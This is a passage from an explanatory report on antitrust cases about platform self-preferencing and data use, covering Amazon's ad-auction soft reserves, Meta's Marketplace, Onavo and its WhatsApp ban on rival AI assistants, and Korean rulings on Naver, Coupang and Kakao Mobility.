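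The FTC alleges that Amazon had by then been adding a "soft reserve" for years. Amazon first calculated the second price and then, once it knew the winner, could raise the charge to its own estimate of what the space was worth. The winner's bid was the only cap. Leaving aside the adjustments for an advert's relevance, the rule is:

price = the lower of (winning bid) and (the higher of second price and soft reserve)

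With bids of $2.00 and $1.00, it works like this:

| Soft reserve | What the winner pays |
|---|---|
| None | $1.01 |
| $1.60 | $1.60 |
| $2.30 | $2.00, its entire bid |

A senior scientist at Amazon called the soft reserve "an invented auction participant". In auctions for Sponsored Products, Amazon's largest advertising format, winners paid their full bid 4% of the time in autumn 2020, according to weekly reports. The FTC puts the share at 30% to 40% in 2021, 70% in 2022, between 52% and 64% for five weeks in late 2023, and about 80% in 2024.

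Amazon does not deny using soft reserves. In its published reply, it explains that a winner pays the soft reserve if it bid more than that, and pays its own bid if it bid less. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the alleged deception. Amazon says that reserves are common in the industry, that nobody ever pays more than they bid, and that its campaign software has described the bid as a maximum since 2018. It also says that the training materials quoted by the FTC are old or simplified, and that few advertisers saw them.

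Amazon also denies that advertisers lost money. It increasingly favoured relevant adverts over high bids, and it estimates that this saved advertisers more than $8 billion between 2021 and 2025. Amazon reached this figure by comparing its auction with one that picks the highest bidder. The FTC instead compares what advertisers paid with the second price that Amazon had calculated for the same auction. Both calculations could be correct, but only the FTC's tests whether Amazon charged what it had told advertisers it would.

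Two of Amazon's own figures fit the FTC's account. Amazon says average winning bids fell by 50% from 2019 to 2024, while the average cost of a click stayed flat after inflation. If a typical winner bid $2.00 and paid 80 cents in 2019, it would have bid $1.00 and still paid about 80 cents in 2024, so the share of its bid that it paid would have doubled from 40% to 80%. Amazon's explanation is that better matching had let relevant adverts win at prices below what the space was worth.

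Amazon's strongest argument is probably that advertisers set bids according to the sales they get, regardless of what they have read about the auction. An advertiser who earns $2.50 from each click may be content to pay $2.00. But if it knew it would pay its full bid, it could try bidding $1.50 and might still win, a practice called bid shading. The FTC points out that Amazon itself began shading its bids aggressively when a large outside exchange switched to charging winners their full bids.

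### Why advertisers could not prove it from their bills

An advertiser charged $1.60 cannot tell from the bill whether another advertiser bid $1.59 or Amazon set a soft reserve of $1.60. The economist William Vickrey, who described the second-price auction in 1961, saw this problem and recommended showing the winner the second-best bid. Amazon does not show that bid, and it reports costs by keyword rather than for each click.

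An advertiser could test whether an auction is second-price by lowering its bid from $2.00 to $1.80. If it still wins and the runner-up's bid stays at $1.00, a second-price auction will charge $1.01 both times. If the charge instead falls from $2.00 to $1.80, something other than the runner-up's bid is setting the price. But rival bids and relevance scores change between auctions, so one comparison proves little. Amazon's automatic bidding can also raise a bid by up to 900% for some placements, so the advertiser may not even know what it bid. *Amazon's answer to the FTC is that the auction is unknowable* (Dina, 2026) highlights Amazon's statement that nobody, including Amazon, can predict the reserve prices in advance.

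Some advertisers became suspicious in December 2021, when Amazon's auction team effectively removed a limit on the surcharges and prices jumped. More than 20 agencies and advertisers complained within days, and agencies told Amazon that pricing for some keywords seemed close to a first-price auction, in which winners pay what they bid. The FTC says that Amazon's staff drafted a reply that attributed the change to shopping patterns around Black Friday. The agencies could see when prices rose and share what they had seen with each other, but they needed Amazon's records to rule out its explanation.

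The FTC's case relies heavily on such records. Amazon says the agency reviewed about 1.5 million pages and chose a handful of careless remarks. The FTC says that in 2024 Amazon told a scientist to avoid the word "surcharge", and that members of the auction team asked ChatGPT for alternatives before settling on "performance premium". An investigator who searched later documents only for "surcharge" could miss the practice.

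The case is at an early stage. Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* reports that the plaintiffs disclosed more details in November 2026, including an allegation that Amazon raised some advertising prices by as much as 250%. The FTC wants a permanent injunction, and the states also want refunds and penalties.

### Lower prices elsewhere and Project Nessie

The FTC's older suit against Amazon, filed with 17 states in September 2023, alleges monopolisation of the markets for online superstores and for marketplace services to sellers. The FTC alleges that Amazon tracks prices across the internet and penalises sellers whose products cost less elsewhere. Amazon used to require equal prices in its contracts, but dropped the requirement in Europe in 2013 and in the United States in 2019. The mechanism that allegedly replaced it, which the FTC calls "Select Competitor –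 Featured Offer Disqualification" (quoted in The Sling), can remove a product from the Buy Box. The FTC also accuses Amazon of moving such products down its search results, according to *The real antitrust case against Amazon* (Singh, 2026).

Suppose a seller needs €20 for a kettle after selling costs. Fees, delivery and advertising on Amazon come to €10, while selling through its own website costs €4. The seller could charge €30 on Amazon and €24 on its website. If it would lose most of its Amazon sales by charging less on its website, it will probably charge €30 in both places. A new marketplace with low fees then has trouble attracting shoppers, because sellers are afraid to offer lower prices there.

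Amazon says its practices promote competition and save customers money. Few shops would want to recommend an offer that customers can find for less elsewhere, so declining to feature one seems reasonable. The harm depends on whether sellers respond by lowering their prices on Amazon or by raising them everywhere else. Research on European hotels that Singh cites supports the FTC's concern. It found that banning similar clauses in contracts with booking websites lowered prices by up to 4%.

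A seller can notice that it lost the Buy Box after cutting a price elsewhere, but it cannot see how many other sellers raised prices to avoid the same penalty. Shoppers cannot see the discounts those sellers never offered. Measuring the penalty's effect on prices requires price histories from many sellers and a record of when Amazon applied it.

The suit also covers Project Nessie, an algorithm that the FTC says identified products whose prices other shops would raise if Amazon did. Suppose Amazon and another shop both sell a kettle for €27, and Amazon raises its price to €29. If the other shop's software automatically matches the increase, Amazon keeps the new price and both earn €2 more per kettle, without the two companies having to communicate. Otherwise, Amazon returns to €27.

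The FTC alleges that Nessie earned Amazon more than $1 billion, and that Amazon switched it off during Prime Day sales and the holiday season, when more people were watching its prices. Amazon says that the FTC has misunderstood the tool, and that Nessie was meant to stop automatic price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, did not work as intended, and ended years ago. Anyone could have seen the price of the kettle rise and the other shop follow, but this also happens when a supplier raises its prices. Amazon's internal records of when it switched Nessie on and off would allow a much better test, because prices on the selected products should change at those times.

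Deleted messages are an issue in this case too. In April 2024, the FTC told the court that Amazon executives, including Jeff Bezos, had used disappearing messages on the Signal app, some of them after they learned of the investigation. Amazon called the accusation baseless and said it had disclosed its employees' limited use of Signal and collected their conversations.

In 2024 the court dismissed some of the states' claims but none of the FTC's. The trial is due to start in late March 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides disagree about whether to keep that date, because a California judge has called the planned January start of a similar state case against Amazon unrealistic.

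## Meta's use of advertisers' data, app monitoring and control of WhatsApp

In November 2024 the European Commission fined Meta €797.72 million, partly for contract terms that let it use the advertising data of businesses it competes with. The Commission's investigation of Amazon's use of seller data ended in commitments from Amazon, so the Meta decision is the stronger precedent on a platform's use of its business customers' data. Meta has also monitored rival apps through a privacy app called Onavo and shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, which it owns. An Australian court penalised two Meta subsidiaries over Onavo, and the Commission ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp, but neither is a final ruling that Meta broke competition law.

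### The tie between Facebook and Marketplace

Facebook Marketplace, which Meta launched in Europe in 2017, is a classified-ads service used mostly by private individuals selling second-hand goods. The European Commission opened formal proceedings in June 2021 and sent Meta its objections in December 2022, according to SCL's *European Commission fines Meta €797.72 million over abusive practices benefitting Facebook Marketplace* (2024). The Commission found two abuses, each based on Meta's dominance in a different market.

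The first abuse was tying, which means supplying one product only together with another. The Commission found Meta dominant in personal social networks and objected that nobody could have Facebook without Marketplace. Wolters Kluwer's *Facebook Marketplace* explains that users saw a Marketplace tile, notifications and listings in their feeds without asking for them, and could not switch them off.

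*AT.40684* (Alessi, 2026) explains why the Commission thought rivals could not make up for this. Buyers go where there are many sellers and vice versa, and most people use only one classified-ads site, so a new site needs a lot of visitors quickly. Marketplace got them from Facebook at no cost, while its rivals had to pay for advertising, some of it on Facebook.

The Commission also compared Marketplace's visitors and sellers with those of its largest rivals over time. Marketplace's growth was consistent with an advantage from the tie, but also with people simply liking the service. Meta gave the second explanation, saying that people use Marketplace "because they want to, not because they have to" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The Commission did not have to decide between these explanations, because it only needed to show that the tie was capable of restricting competition.

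### The terms on advertising data

The second abuse relied on Meta's dominance in display advertising on social media. Rival classified-ads sites can hardly avoid advertising on Facebook. When a user clicks on one of their adverts, Meta immediately knows who it was. Its terms allowed it to use this information for Marketplace, for example to promote Marketplace to that user or to choose which products to show them first.

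Suppose a rival site advertises second-hand bicycles on Facebook and pays €100 for 200 clicks. One in ten of the people who click buys a bicycle that week, compared with one in 500 Facebook users in general. Meta's terms let Marketplace use the click data for free to promote its own bicycles to the same 200 people, which reaches 20 buyers. Without that data, Marketplace would have to promote its bicycles to 10,000 people to reach as many buyers.

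The Commission treated the terms as unfair trading conditions, one of the examples of abuse listed in Article 102. Wolters Kluwer describes a three-part test that the Commission had already set out in a case about Apple's App Store. The test requires that the dominant company imposed the terms, that they harm its trading partners or others, and that they are unnecessary or disproportionate for any legitimate aim. Meta had imposed its terms on the rival sites, which bore higher costs and risks and received no compensation for the data. Meta could have sold them advertising without reserving the right to use their data for Marketplace.

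Under this test, the terms themselves were the abuse. The Commission did not have to prove that Meta had used the data or that competition had suffered, although Alessi notes that the Commission had evidence of past use. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how much Marketplace gained from the data. Such a case is also much easier to prove than one about internal conduct, because rivals can read the terms they have to accept but cannot see which records a ranking system uses.

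The reasoning might also apply to other contracts that give a platform's own business free use of its customers' data, as Amazon's contracts with its sellers did. The EU courts have not yet ruled on whether the reasoning is correct.

### Retraining, the appeal and the British commitments

The Commission told Meta to retrain the models behind its advertising services to remove the benefit of the data, according to Crofts (2025), in *Meta ordered to unwind historic data benefits in EU’s Marketplace decision*. Meta called such measures illegal and disproportionate. New contract terms can stop Meta from using new clicks, but a model already trained on old clicks may keep its better predictions even after Meta deletes the records. Retraining is difficult to verify from outside, because an auditor would need to know which data went into both the old model and the new one.

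Meta has asked the General Court to annul the decision. MLex's *Meta’s appeal over Facebook Marketplace fine published by EU court* (2025) reports that its seven pleas dispute both abuses, the market definition, the size of the fine and the remedies. Meta also argues that the Commission ignored a thriving market for classified ads, according to Retail Systems' *EU fines Meta €797.72m over Facebook Marketplace trading conditions*. The infringement decision stands unless the court annuls it. In a separate case in June 2026, the same court annulled Marketplace's designation under the Digital Markets Act, as announced in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), but this did not affect the fine.

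While it appeals, Meta has tried to address the Commission's objections. Meta's *Our Response to the European Commission’s Decision on Facebook Marketplace* (2024) describes a test, launched in January 2025, that let people in Germany, France and the United States browse eBay listings on Marketplace and buy the items on eBay. This gives one rival some of the visitors that Facebook brings to Marketplace, so it mainly addresses Meta's tying of Marketplace to Facebook. It does not limit Meta's use of advertisers' data, and it may even show Meta which eBay listings people open.

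In the United Kingdom, the CMA accepted commitments from Meta on 3 November 2023, the same day it accepted Amazon's. Competitors that advertised with Meta could opt out of having their advertising data used to improve Marketplace. The CMA's *Investigation into Meta's (formerly Facebook) use of data* records a change in August 2024 that let Meta instead exclude certain types of all advertisers' data. This blanket exclusion should be easier to check, because any excluded data found in Marketplace's systems is a breach, and an auditor doesn't have to establish which advertisers opted out and trace their data.

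### Onavo's view of rival apps

The Onavo Protect app gave Meta information even about companies that did not advertise with it or use its services. It was a free VPN, an app that sends a phone's internet traffic through the operator's servers. Meta, then called Facebook, bought the app's Israeli developer in 2013. Encryption hides the content of most traffic but usually not its destination, so a VPN's operator can work out which apps people use, how often and for how long.

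Public download charts contain much less information. Suppose two photo apps have each had a million downloads. Among 100,000 VPN users, 1,000 have installed each app. Three months later, 100 still open the first app every day, while 600 open the second. The apps look equally successful in the download chart, but the VPN's owner can see that only the second is likely to become a serious competitor. It can then copy the app or try to buy the company before others notice. VPN users may not be typical, so the figures are estimates, but they are better than anything most rivals have.

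The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2017 that Facebook used Onavo's data to follow competitors. Six4Three, a small app developer, obtained internal Facebook documents in a lawsuit against the company in California, where the court sealed them. In November 2018 Six4Three's founder took the documents on a trip to London, and a committee of the British Parliament compelled him to hand them over. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, published about 250 pages that December.

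The documents included charts from 2013 comparing how many people used WhatsApp and other apps. Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in February 2014 for about $19 billion. Collins concluded that Onavo's data had helped Facebook decide which companies to buy and which to treat as threats. The charts show that Facebook was watching WhatsApp closely before the purchase, but it might still have bought the company without them, since WhatsApp announced its own user numbers. Facebook replied that companies had long used such market research and that it told Onavo's users what data it collected.

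Advertisers made more serious allegations in a later lawsuit in California. According to documents that the court unsealed in 2024, Mark Zuckerberg complained in 2016 that Facebook had no analytics on Snapchat because its traffic was encrypted. The advertisers allege that Onavo's team then developed software that made a participant's phone accept Facebook's server as if it were Snapchat's, so that Facebook could decrypt the usage data Snapchat sent. They say Facebook later did the same with YouTube and Amazon. Meta called the claims baseless and irrelevant to the case. Apple forced Onavo Protect out of its app store in 2018, and Facebook closed the service in 2019.

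### The Australian penalty and the American judgment

In July 2023 the Federal Court of Australia ordered two Meta subsidiaries, Facebook Israel and Onavo Inc., to pay A$10 million each. Their app-store listings presented Onavo Protect as a way to keep data safe but did not adequately disclose that Meta would use the data for its own commercial purposes. The ruling undermines Facebook's claim that it had told users enough, at least for the Australian listings from February 2016 to October 2017. But the court applied consumer law and did not decide whether monitoring rivals harmed competition.

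The FTC challenged the acquisitions themselves, arguing that Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove competitors. It cited Onavo's data as one way Facebook had tracked such threats. Facebook bought Instagram before it bought Onavo, so it can't have chosen Instagram as a target using data it got by owning Onavo.

Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. He required the FTC to prove that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the trial, not just when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp, and found that the FTC had not done so. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends. They spent much of the rest watching videos that they could also find on TikTok or YouTube. Once he counted those apps as competitors, Meta's market share was too small to show monopoly power. He therefore did not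 need to decide whether the acquisitions had been anticompetitive, and he did not rule on Meta's use of Onavo to find companies to buy. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

The European Commission had reached a different conclusion a year earlier. Alessi records that the Commission's market for personal social networks included TikTok but not YouTube, and that Meta still had a very high share. Boasberg thought that adding TikTok alone would have defeated the FTC's case. The two authorities examined different regions and periods, and market share also depends on whether one counts users or time spent, so one authority can find a company dominant while another finds that it faces strong competition on similar facts.

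### WhatsApp's ban on rival AI assistants

Businesses use the WhatsApp for Business API to connect their own systems to WhatsApp, for example to confirm orders. AI companies used it to let people chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity or the Spanish assistant Luzia inside WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms to exclude general-purpose AI assistants. PPC Land (2026) reports that the ban applied only where AI was the main function on offer, so a shop could still use AI in its customer service. Assistants already on WhatsApp had until 15 January 2026 to leave, after which only Meta AI remained.

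Italy's competition authority intervened first, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* recounts, and Brazil's followed in January. The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta a statement of objections in February. On 4 March 2026, Meta let the assistants return for a fee.

The Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban. A price per message that a shop can easily afford can make an AI assistant unprofitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that WhatsApp charges five cents for each message a business sends. A shop that sends two messages about an order pays ten cents, which is trivial compared with the sale. An assistant that answers 100 questions a month for each user pays €5 per user, so if it earns €1 from each, it loses €4. Meta could charge its own assistant the same price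 without any loss to the group, as with Google Shopping's bids in Google's auction. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, announced that the real fee was unsustainable for competitors but did not provide details (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

### Why the Commission did not wait

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 2025. The order is an interim measure, which is binding but issued before an investigation is finished, so the findings are provisional. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) lists two conditions for such a measure, an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission had used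 this power only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

The long wait for a final judgment in Google Shopping shows why acting quickly might matter. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) argued that the market for AI assistants could likewise tip towards one company before the investigation ended. AI assistants may benefit from the same feedback loop between users and data as search engines. Restoring competitors' access several years later would not give them back those users or that data.

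The law firm Steptoe points out that Meta withdrew access it had already given. The *Bronner* requirement of indispensability usually applies to a first refusal, but the threshold can be lower when a company closes something it had voluntarily opened. This distinction is reasonable because other companies may have built products that rely on the access, but a platform that expects to be unable to withdraw access may decide never to offer it. Steptoe still expects indispensability to be a central question in the main case.

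Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The complaint is reasonable for ChatGPT, which hardly needs WhatsApp to find users, but less convincing for a small assistant such as Luzia. Ribera had already answered the charge of overreach, saying that Meta only had to return to its own earlier terms. Meta had also offered a month of free access in May (Hancock, 2026, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*), but a month would not have protected assistants during an investigation that could last years.

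The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists three arguments the Commission rejected: that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding rivals, and that the fees had restored meaningful access. The technical argument is the hardest for outsiders to assess, because only Meta knows how much load the assistants placed on its systems.

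Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The appeal does not by itself suspend the order, which remains in force until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover. When the law firm Steptoe wrote its analysis, the five-day deadline had passed, but nobody had publicly confirmed that access had been restored. Steptoe also notes that the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, but the court suspended them within months because it doubted both the legal reasoning and the claim that the harm was irreparable.

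## South Korean rulings on Naver, Coupang and Kakao Mobility

South Korea's competition authority, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), has fined three companies over algorithms that it said favoured their own businesses. In its case against Naver, which runs the country's largest search engine, the KFTC obtained evidence that outsiders rarely see, including the dates and values of individual ranking changes and emails in which staff discussed them. The Supreme Court nevertheless overturned a ruling against Naver in October 2025, because showing that a company changed a ranking in its own favour does not prove that the change harmed competition.

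### Five changes to Naver's shopping search

Naver Shopping is a comparison service that lists products from many online shops. Since 2012 Naver has also run a marketplace, now called Smart Store, whose products appear in Naver Shopping beside those of rival marketplaces such as Gmarket and 11st. The KFTC first investigated Naver's search practices in 2013 and closed the case with commitments a year later, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Cursory Overview of Self-Preferencing in Korea*. The agency opened a new case after the European Commission's 2017 decision on Google Shopping. In October 2020 it announced a fine of about 26.5 billion won, later set at 26.6 billion.

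Naver ranked products in two steps, as the Korea Fair Trade Commission's *부당하게 자사 서비스를 우선 노출한 네이버 쇼핑·동영상 제재* (2020) explains. It first scored them on relevance, which included popularity. It then rescored the top 300 with a "diversity function", meant to vary the results, and the best 120 filled the first three pages. The KFTC objected to five changes at the second step:

| Date | What Naver changed | In force until |
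|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | Multiplied rival marketplaces' scores by a factor below 1, such as 0.975 | September 2013 |
| July 2012 | Guaranteed its own marketplace 15% of the places on each page, and 20% from December | September 2013 |
| January 2013 | Multiplied the sales index of its own marketplace's products by 1.5 | September 2013 |
| September 2013 | Applied a rule against repeated results to each rival marketplace as a whole, but to its own sellers one by one | August 2020 |
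| April 2015 | Raised the limit on its own marketplace's products from eight to ten per page of 40 | August 2020 |

A factor of 0.975 lowers a rival's product from 100 points to 97.5, which puts it behind every Smart Store product with 98. When hundreds of products have similar scores, this small reduction can move the product down many places in the ranking.

The rule against repeated results is harder to recognise as favouritism. It moved products down when several from the same shop appeared in a row, and Naver counted all of Gmarket as one shop but each Smart Store seller as a separate shop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five sellers on each platform offer kettles that start with 100 points, and that each further product from the same shop loses another 10% of its score. The Gmarket kettles would score 100, 90, 81, 73 and 66, while the Smart Store kettles would all keep 100. The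 effect was so strong that Naver introduced the limit of eight per page because it worried that Smart Store products would flood the results.

Naver explained the difference by saying that sellers on rival marketplaces had no contract with Naver Shopping and that the marketplaces decided whether to take part, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Responds to Fair Trade Commission Fine*. Counting each marketplace as one shop therefore matched Naver's contracts, although shoppers would have seen five different sellers. Naver also said that it had given extra weight to every shop that supplied sales data, not just its own marketplace.

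### What the staff emails add

The emails help show why Naver kept the rule. After members of South Korea's parliament complained about the number of Smart Store products, Naver considered applying the rule equally to its own marketplace and its rivals'. It simulated the change in September 2013 and found that far fewer Smart Store products would appear on the first page. It then kept the unequal version.

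The 2015 emails concern Naver Pay, a payment service that Naver was about to launch. Smart Store sellers had to use it, so showing more of their products would also promote the service. The executive in charge asked the search team for help. One employee suggested raising the limit by five percentage points at a time and watching how outsiders reacted, while another worried that somebody was surely counting.

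If the limit of eight Smart Store products in 40 was often reached, many pages would have shown exactly eight, and an outsider who collected enough pages would have noticed the pattern. But the outsider could not have learned that Naver had simulated equal treatment and rejected it.

### From a higher ranking to a larger market share

The KFTC also reported that Smart Store's share of the products displayed in Naver Shopping rose from 12.7% in March 2015 to 26.2% in March 2018. Smart Store's share of sales on South Korean marketplaces rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in the first half of 2018, while the largest rival's fell from 38.3% to 28.7%.

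These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the comparison of displayed products begins after Naver had made four of the five changes and withdrawn three of them. Naver introduced only the higher limit during the period, which allowed Smart Store at most five more percentage points of a page, but its share rose by 13.5 points. The unequal rule remained in force and may have helped more as Smart Store gained sellers, but its products may also have appeared more often simply because there were more of them.

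Naver denied excluding anyone. It said its shopping service competed with other comparison sites such as Danawa and Enuri, not with marketplaces, as Asia Economy's *[2020 National Audit] Naver Shopping CEO Explains Fair Trade Commission Fines* (2020) reports. The Seoul High Court sided with the KFTC on 14 December 2022. It inferred intent from internal documents and from Naver's research into how each change affected Smart Store. It considered Smart Store's faster growth sufficient evidence of actual or likely harm.

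### Why the Supreme Court disagreed

The Supreme Court's *2023두32709 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025) unanimously set that ruling aside on 16 October. The judges accepted that Naver had treated its own marketplace better than rival marketplaces. But they held that South Korean law does not require a dominant platform to treat competitors equally, so the KFTC had to prove a specific risk to competition among marketplaces, such as higher prices, less innovation or fewer strong rivals. If the KFTC showed that such harm had happened, a court could presume both the risk and the intent.

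The evidence on the marketplaces was less clear than Smart Store's growth suggested. Only a relatively small share of the rivals' sales came through Naver Shopping, because most of their customers visited them directly. If a marketplace loses a quarter of its sales through Naver Shopping, its total sales fall by 5% if Naver Shopping accounted for 20% of them, and by 20% if it accounted for 80%. Google's rivals in comparison shopping were much closer to the 80% case.

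The rivals' sales also rose throughout the period, they kept their sellers, and strong new competitors entered the market. A company can lose market share while it grows. If the whole market grew by half, for example, the largest rival would have sold about 12% more in 2018 than in 2015 despite its smaller share. It might have grown faster under an equal ranking, so its growth does not rule out harm. The Supreme Court said that the High Court should have examined whether Smart Store grew because of the algorithm changes, a better service or an expanding market.

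On intent, the Supreme Court considered it normal for a search company to study how a change affects its results. It also noted that Naver had changed the algorithm dozens of times and that the KFTC had selected five changes that favoured Naver. This is a serious objection to a case based on a history of code changes. If a company makes 40 changes and each is as likely to help its own products as to hurt them, about 20 will help, and presenting five of those is not evidence of intent.

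But the objection is less convincing when a rule applies only to the company's own marketplace. A factor used only in Smart Store's sales index cannot favour Smart Store by accident. The court also didn't discuss the 2013 simulation, which is better evidence of intent than the direction of any single change because it shows that Naver rejected a specific alternative. The KFTC could answer the objection by listing all the changes and the effect Naver expected each to have on shoppers and on Smart Store. If Naver regularly abandoned changes that improved the results but hurt Smart Store, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation.

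IFLR's *South Korea*, a summary sponsored by Naver's law firm, Kim & Chang, says the Supreme Court held that intent was not proven. The judgment is more limited on intent. In it, the Supreme Court criticises the High Court for failing to consider the whole history and sends the case back. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* describes the ruling as a welcome correction, but also records that a KFTC director accused the court of "moving backwards" on platforms. Yong Lim, a law professor at Seoul National University, interprets the ruling to mean that the KFTC needs evidence in each case and cannot rely on a platform's presence in several markets. *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand* (Lee, 2026) reports that new hearings began at the Seoul High Court on 30 April 2026.

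### Extra points for Naver's own videos

The KFTC also fined Naver 200 million won over its video search, which Naver overhauled in August 2017. The new algorithm gave extra points to videos in a curated section of Naver TV, Naver's own video service. It also relied heavily on keywords. Naver explained the importance of keywords to its own video staff but did not tell rival video sites about the overhaul. Almost two years later, 65% of Naver TV's videos had keywords, compared with 1.4% of AfreecaTV's and almost none at several other rivals.

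The KFTC compared how often videos appeared at the top of the results in five days before the overhaul and five days after it:

| Source of the videos | Change in appearances |
|---|---|
| Naver TV, curated section | +43.1% |
| Naver TV, outside that section | +7.3% |
| Pandora TV | −46.2% |
| GomTV | −51.0% |
| YouTube | +60.4% |

YouTube's videos gained the most even though they received no extra points, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole overhaul and cannot isolate the effect of the points. The difference of about 36 percentage points between the two groups of Naver TV videos is a better estimate of that effect because the overhaul applied to both, but the curated videos may also have had better keywords.

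In *2023두38219 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (6 November 2025), the Supreme Court sent the claim about the extra points back to the High Court. Naver had reviewed the curated videos before accepting them, so favouring them could have benefited viewers. The KFTC had not shown that Naver's videos gained markedly more than videos in general, or that viewers overestimated their quality. The Supreme Court also upheld the High Court's rejection of the claim about keywords, because Naver had not been shown to use its information advantage to mislead viewers.

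### Do shoppers understand a ranking?

Both Naver cases included a charge of deceiving customers, which does not require proof of a dominant position. In the shopping case, the Supreme Court thought an ordinary shopper would not take the default order of results as a pure measure of quality. Naver had explained that this order combined relevance, popularity and trustworthiness, and shoppers could sort by price or number of reviews instead.

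The KFTC has since run a randomised trial, published in June 2026, in which 3,072 people shopped in a virtual store (Yang, 2026). Putting the platform's own products at the top sharply increased purchases of them, and neither labels nor notices about the ranking criteria were enough to correct this. Seo (2026) reports in *가격 10% 더 비싼데 검색 상단에 노출되니 구매율 '쑥'* that among some shoppers who looked at the notice, the share buying the favoured products was about 18.4 percentage points lower. But these shoppers chose to read it and may have been more careful to begin with. The trial casts doubt on how much explaining the ranking protects shoppers, but it does not measure whether rival marketplaces lose enough customers to weaken competition.

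### Coupang's rankings and employee reviews

Coupang, South Korea's leading online retailer, sells its own stock alongside products from independent sellers. Kwon, Seok and Yeom report in *Coupang fined 140 billion won for manipulating search results for private brands* that on 13 June 2024 the KFTC announced a fine of 140 billion won, about $100 million, and referred the company to prosecutors. The KFTC later set the fine at about 162.8 billion won.

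The KFTC accused Coupang of raising at least 64,250 of its own products in search results since 2019, including its own brands and other companies' brands that it stocked. It also said 2,297 employees had written 72,614 reviews of at least 7,342 own-brand products, giving them an average of 4.8 stars.

That is about ten reviews per product, and they affect the average rating most when a product is new. If ten employees give a kettle an average of 4.8 stars and the first five customers give it 3, shoppers see 4.2. After 100 customers have given it 3 stars, the average is about 3.2.

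Coupang compared its rankings to a shop's choice of what to put on its shelves, and said that reviews by employees were labelled as such. The KFTC replied that the labels were missing at first and later easy to overlook. Coupang challenged the decision in the Seoul High Court. While the case was pending, the court suspended the order requiring Coupang to change its practices, but it did not suspend the fine. Prosecutors indicted the company over the search rankings on 1 May 2025.

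The KFTC relied on the rule against deceiving customers, so it did not have to prove that Coupang was dominant or had harmed competition. The Naver judgment makes the claim about rankings harder to win, because Coupang also explained its default order and let shoppers sort results differently. The claim about reviews looks stronger, because shoppers may expect a shop to promote its own goods but usually read a review as an independent customer's opinion.

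### Kakao Mobility's dispatch of taxis

Kakao Mobility runs the taxi-hailing app Kakao T and a taxi franchise, Kakao T Blue. It had more than 90% of the market for taxi-hailing apps and about 74% of the market for franchised taxis, according to Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025). The KFTC concluded that the app gave affiliated taxis priority and left less profitable trips of under one kilometre to other drivers. It said in its submission to the OECD's *Algorithmic competition* (2023) that Kakao Mobility had "secretly manipulated" the dispatch algorithm to expand its franchise. The KFTC announced a fine of 25.7 billion won in February 2023, which later became 27.1 billion.

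Kakao Mobility said it favoured drivers with higher acceptance rates because this shortened passengers' waits. The KFTC objected that affiliated drivers' rates were bound to be higher, because they received calls automatically while other drivers had to accept each one. Comparing drivers with the same acceptance rate would hide this advantage, just as controlling for Prime eligibility hides a similar advantage in studies of Amazon.

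The Seoul High Court overturned the decision in May 2025, finding it difficult to conclude that Kakao Mobility had discriminated. The KFTC therefore lost on whether there was discrimination at all, whereas in the Naver shopping case the Supreme Court accepted that Naver had favoured its own marketplace but questioned the effect on competition.

### The demand for rivals' trip data

A separate case concerns four competing taxi franchises whose drivers also took ordinary calls through Kakao T. The KFTC found that from 2021 Kakao Mobility demanded that the franchises pay a fee or share information about their drivers and trips, including trips booked through their own apps. If they refused, it would block their drivers from ordinary Kakao T calls. Two agreed. Kakao Mobility blocked drivers of the other two, Uber's South Korean taxi service and Tada, and Tada later agreed as well.

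With those records, Kakao Mobility could have seen where a competitor's customers travelled and when the competitor was short of taxis. A competitor that refused to share them would have found it harder to keep its drivers, who needed Kakao T calls. Kakao Mobility said it wanted to prevent drivers from accepting a call in one app and cancelling it for a better one in another, which inconvenienced passengers. That aim is legitimate, but a record of cancelled Kakao T calls would probably have been enough to achieve it without revealing a competitor's other trips.

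In October 2024 the KFTC announced a fine of 72.4 billion won against Kakao Mobility, then cut it to about 15.1 billion that December after recalculating the relevant revenue. The company said it would contest the decision in court. As with Meta's advertising terms, the competitors had seen the demand themselves, so the KFTC did not need the dispatch code to prove it.

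## The EU Digital Markets Act and its duties without proof of harm

The founders of Foundem waited almost fifteen years for a final judgment on Google Shopping, and a South Korean court is still considering ranking changes that Naver made between 2012 and 2015. The EU adopted the Digital Markets Act in 2022 partly because such cases take so long. Under the Act, the European Commission names a company a gatekeeper for a particular service, without having to prove dominance and a potential effect on competition in each case. A fixed list of duties then applies to that service, even if nobody has shown any harm.

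### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

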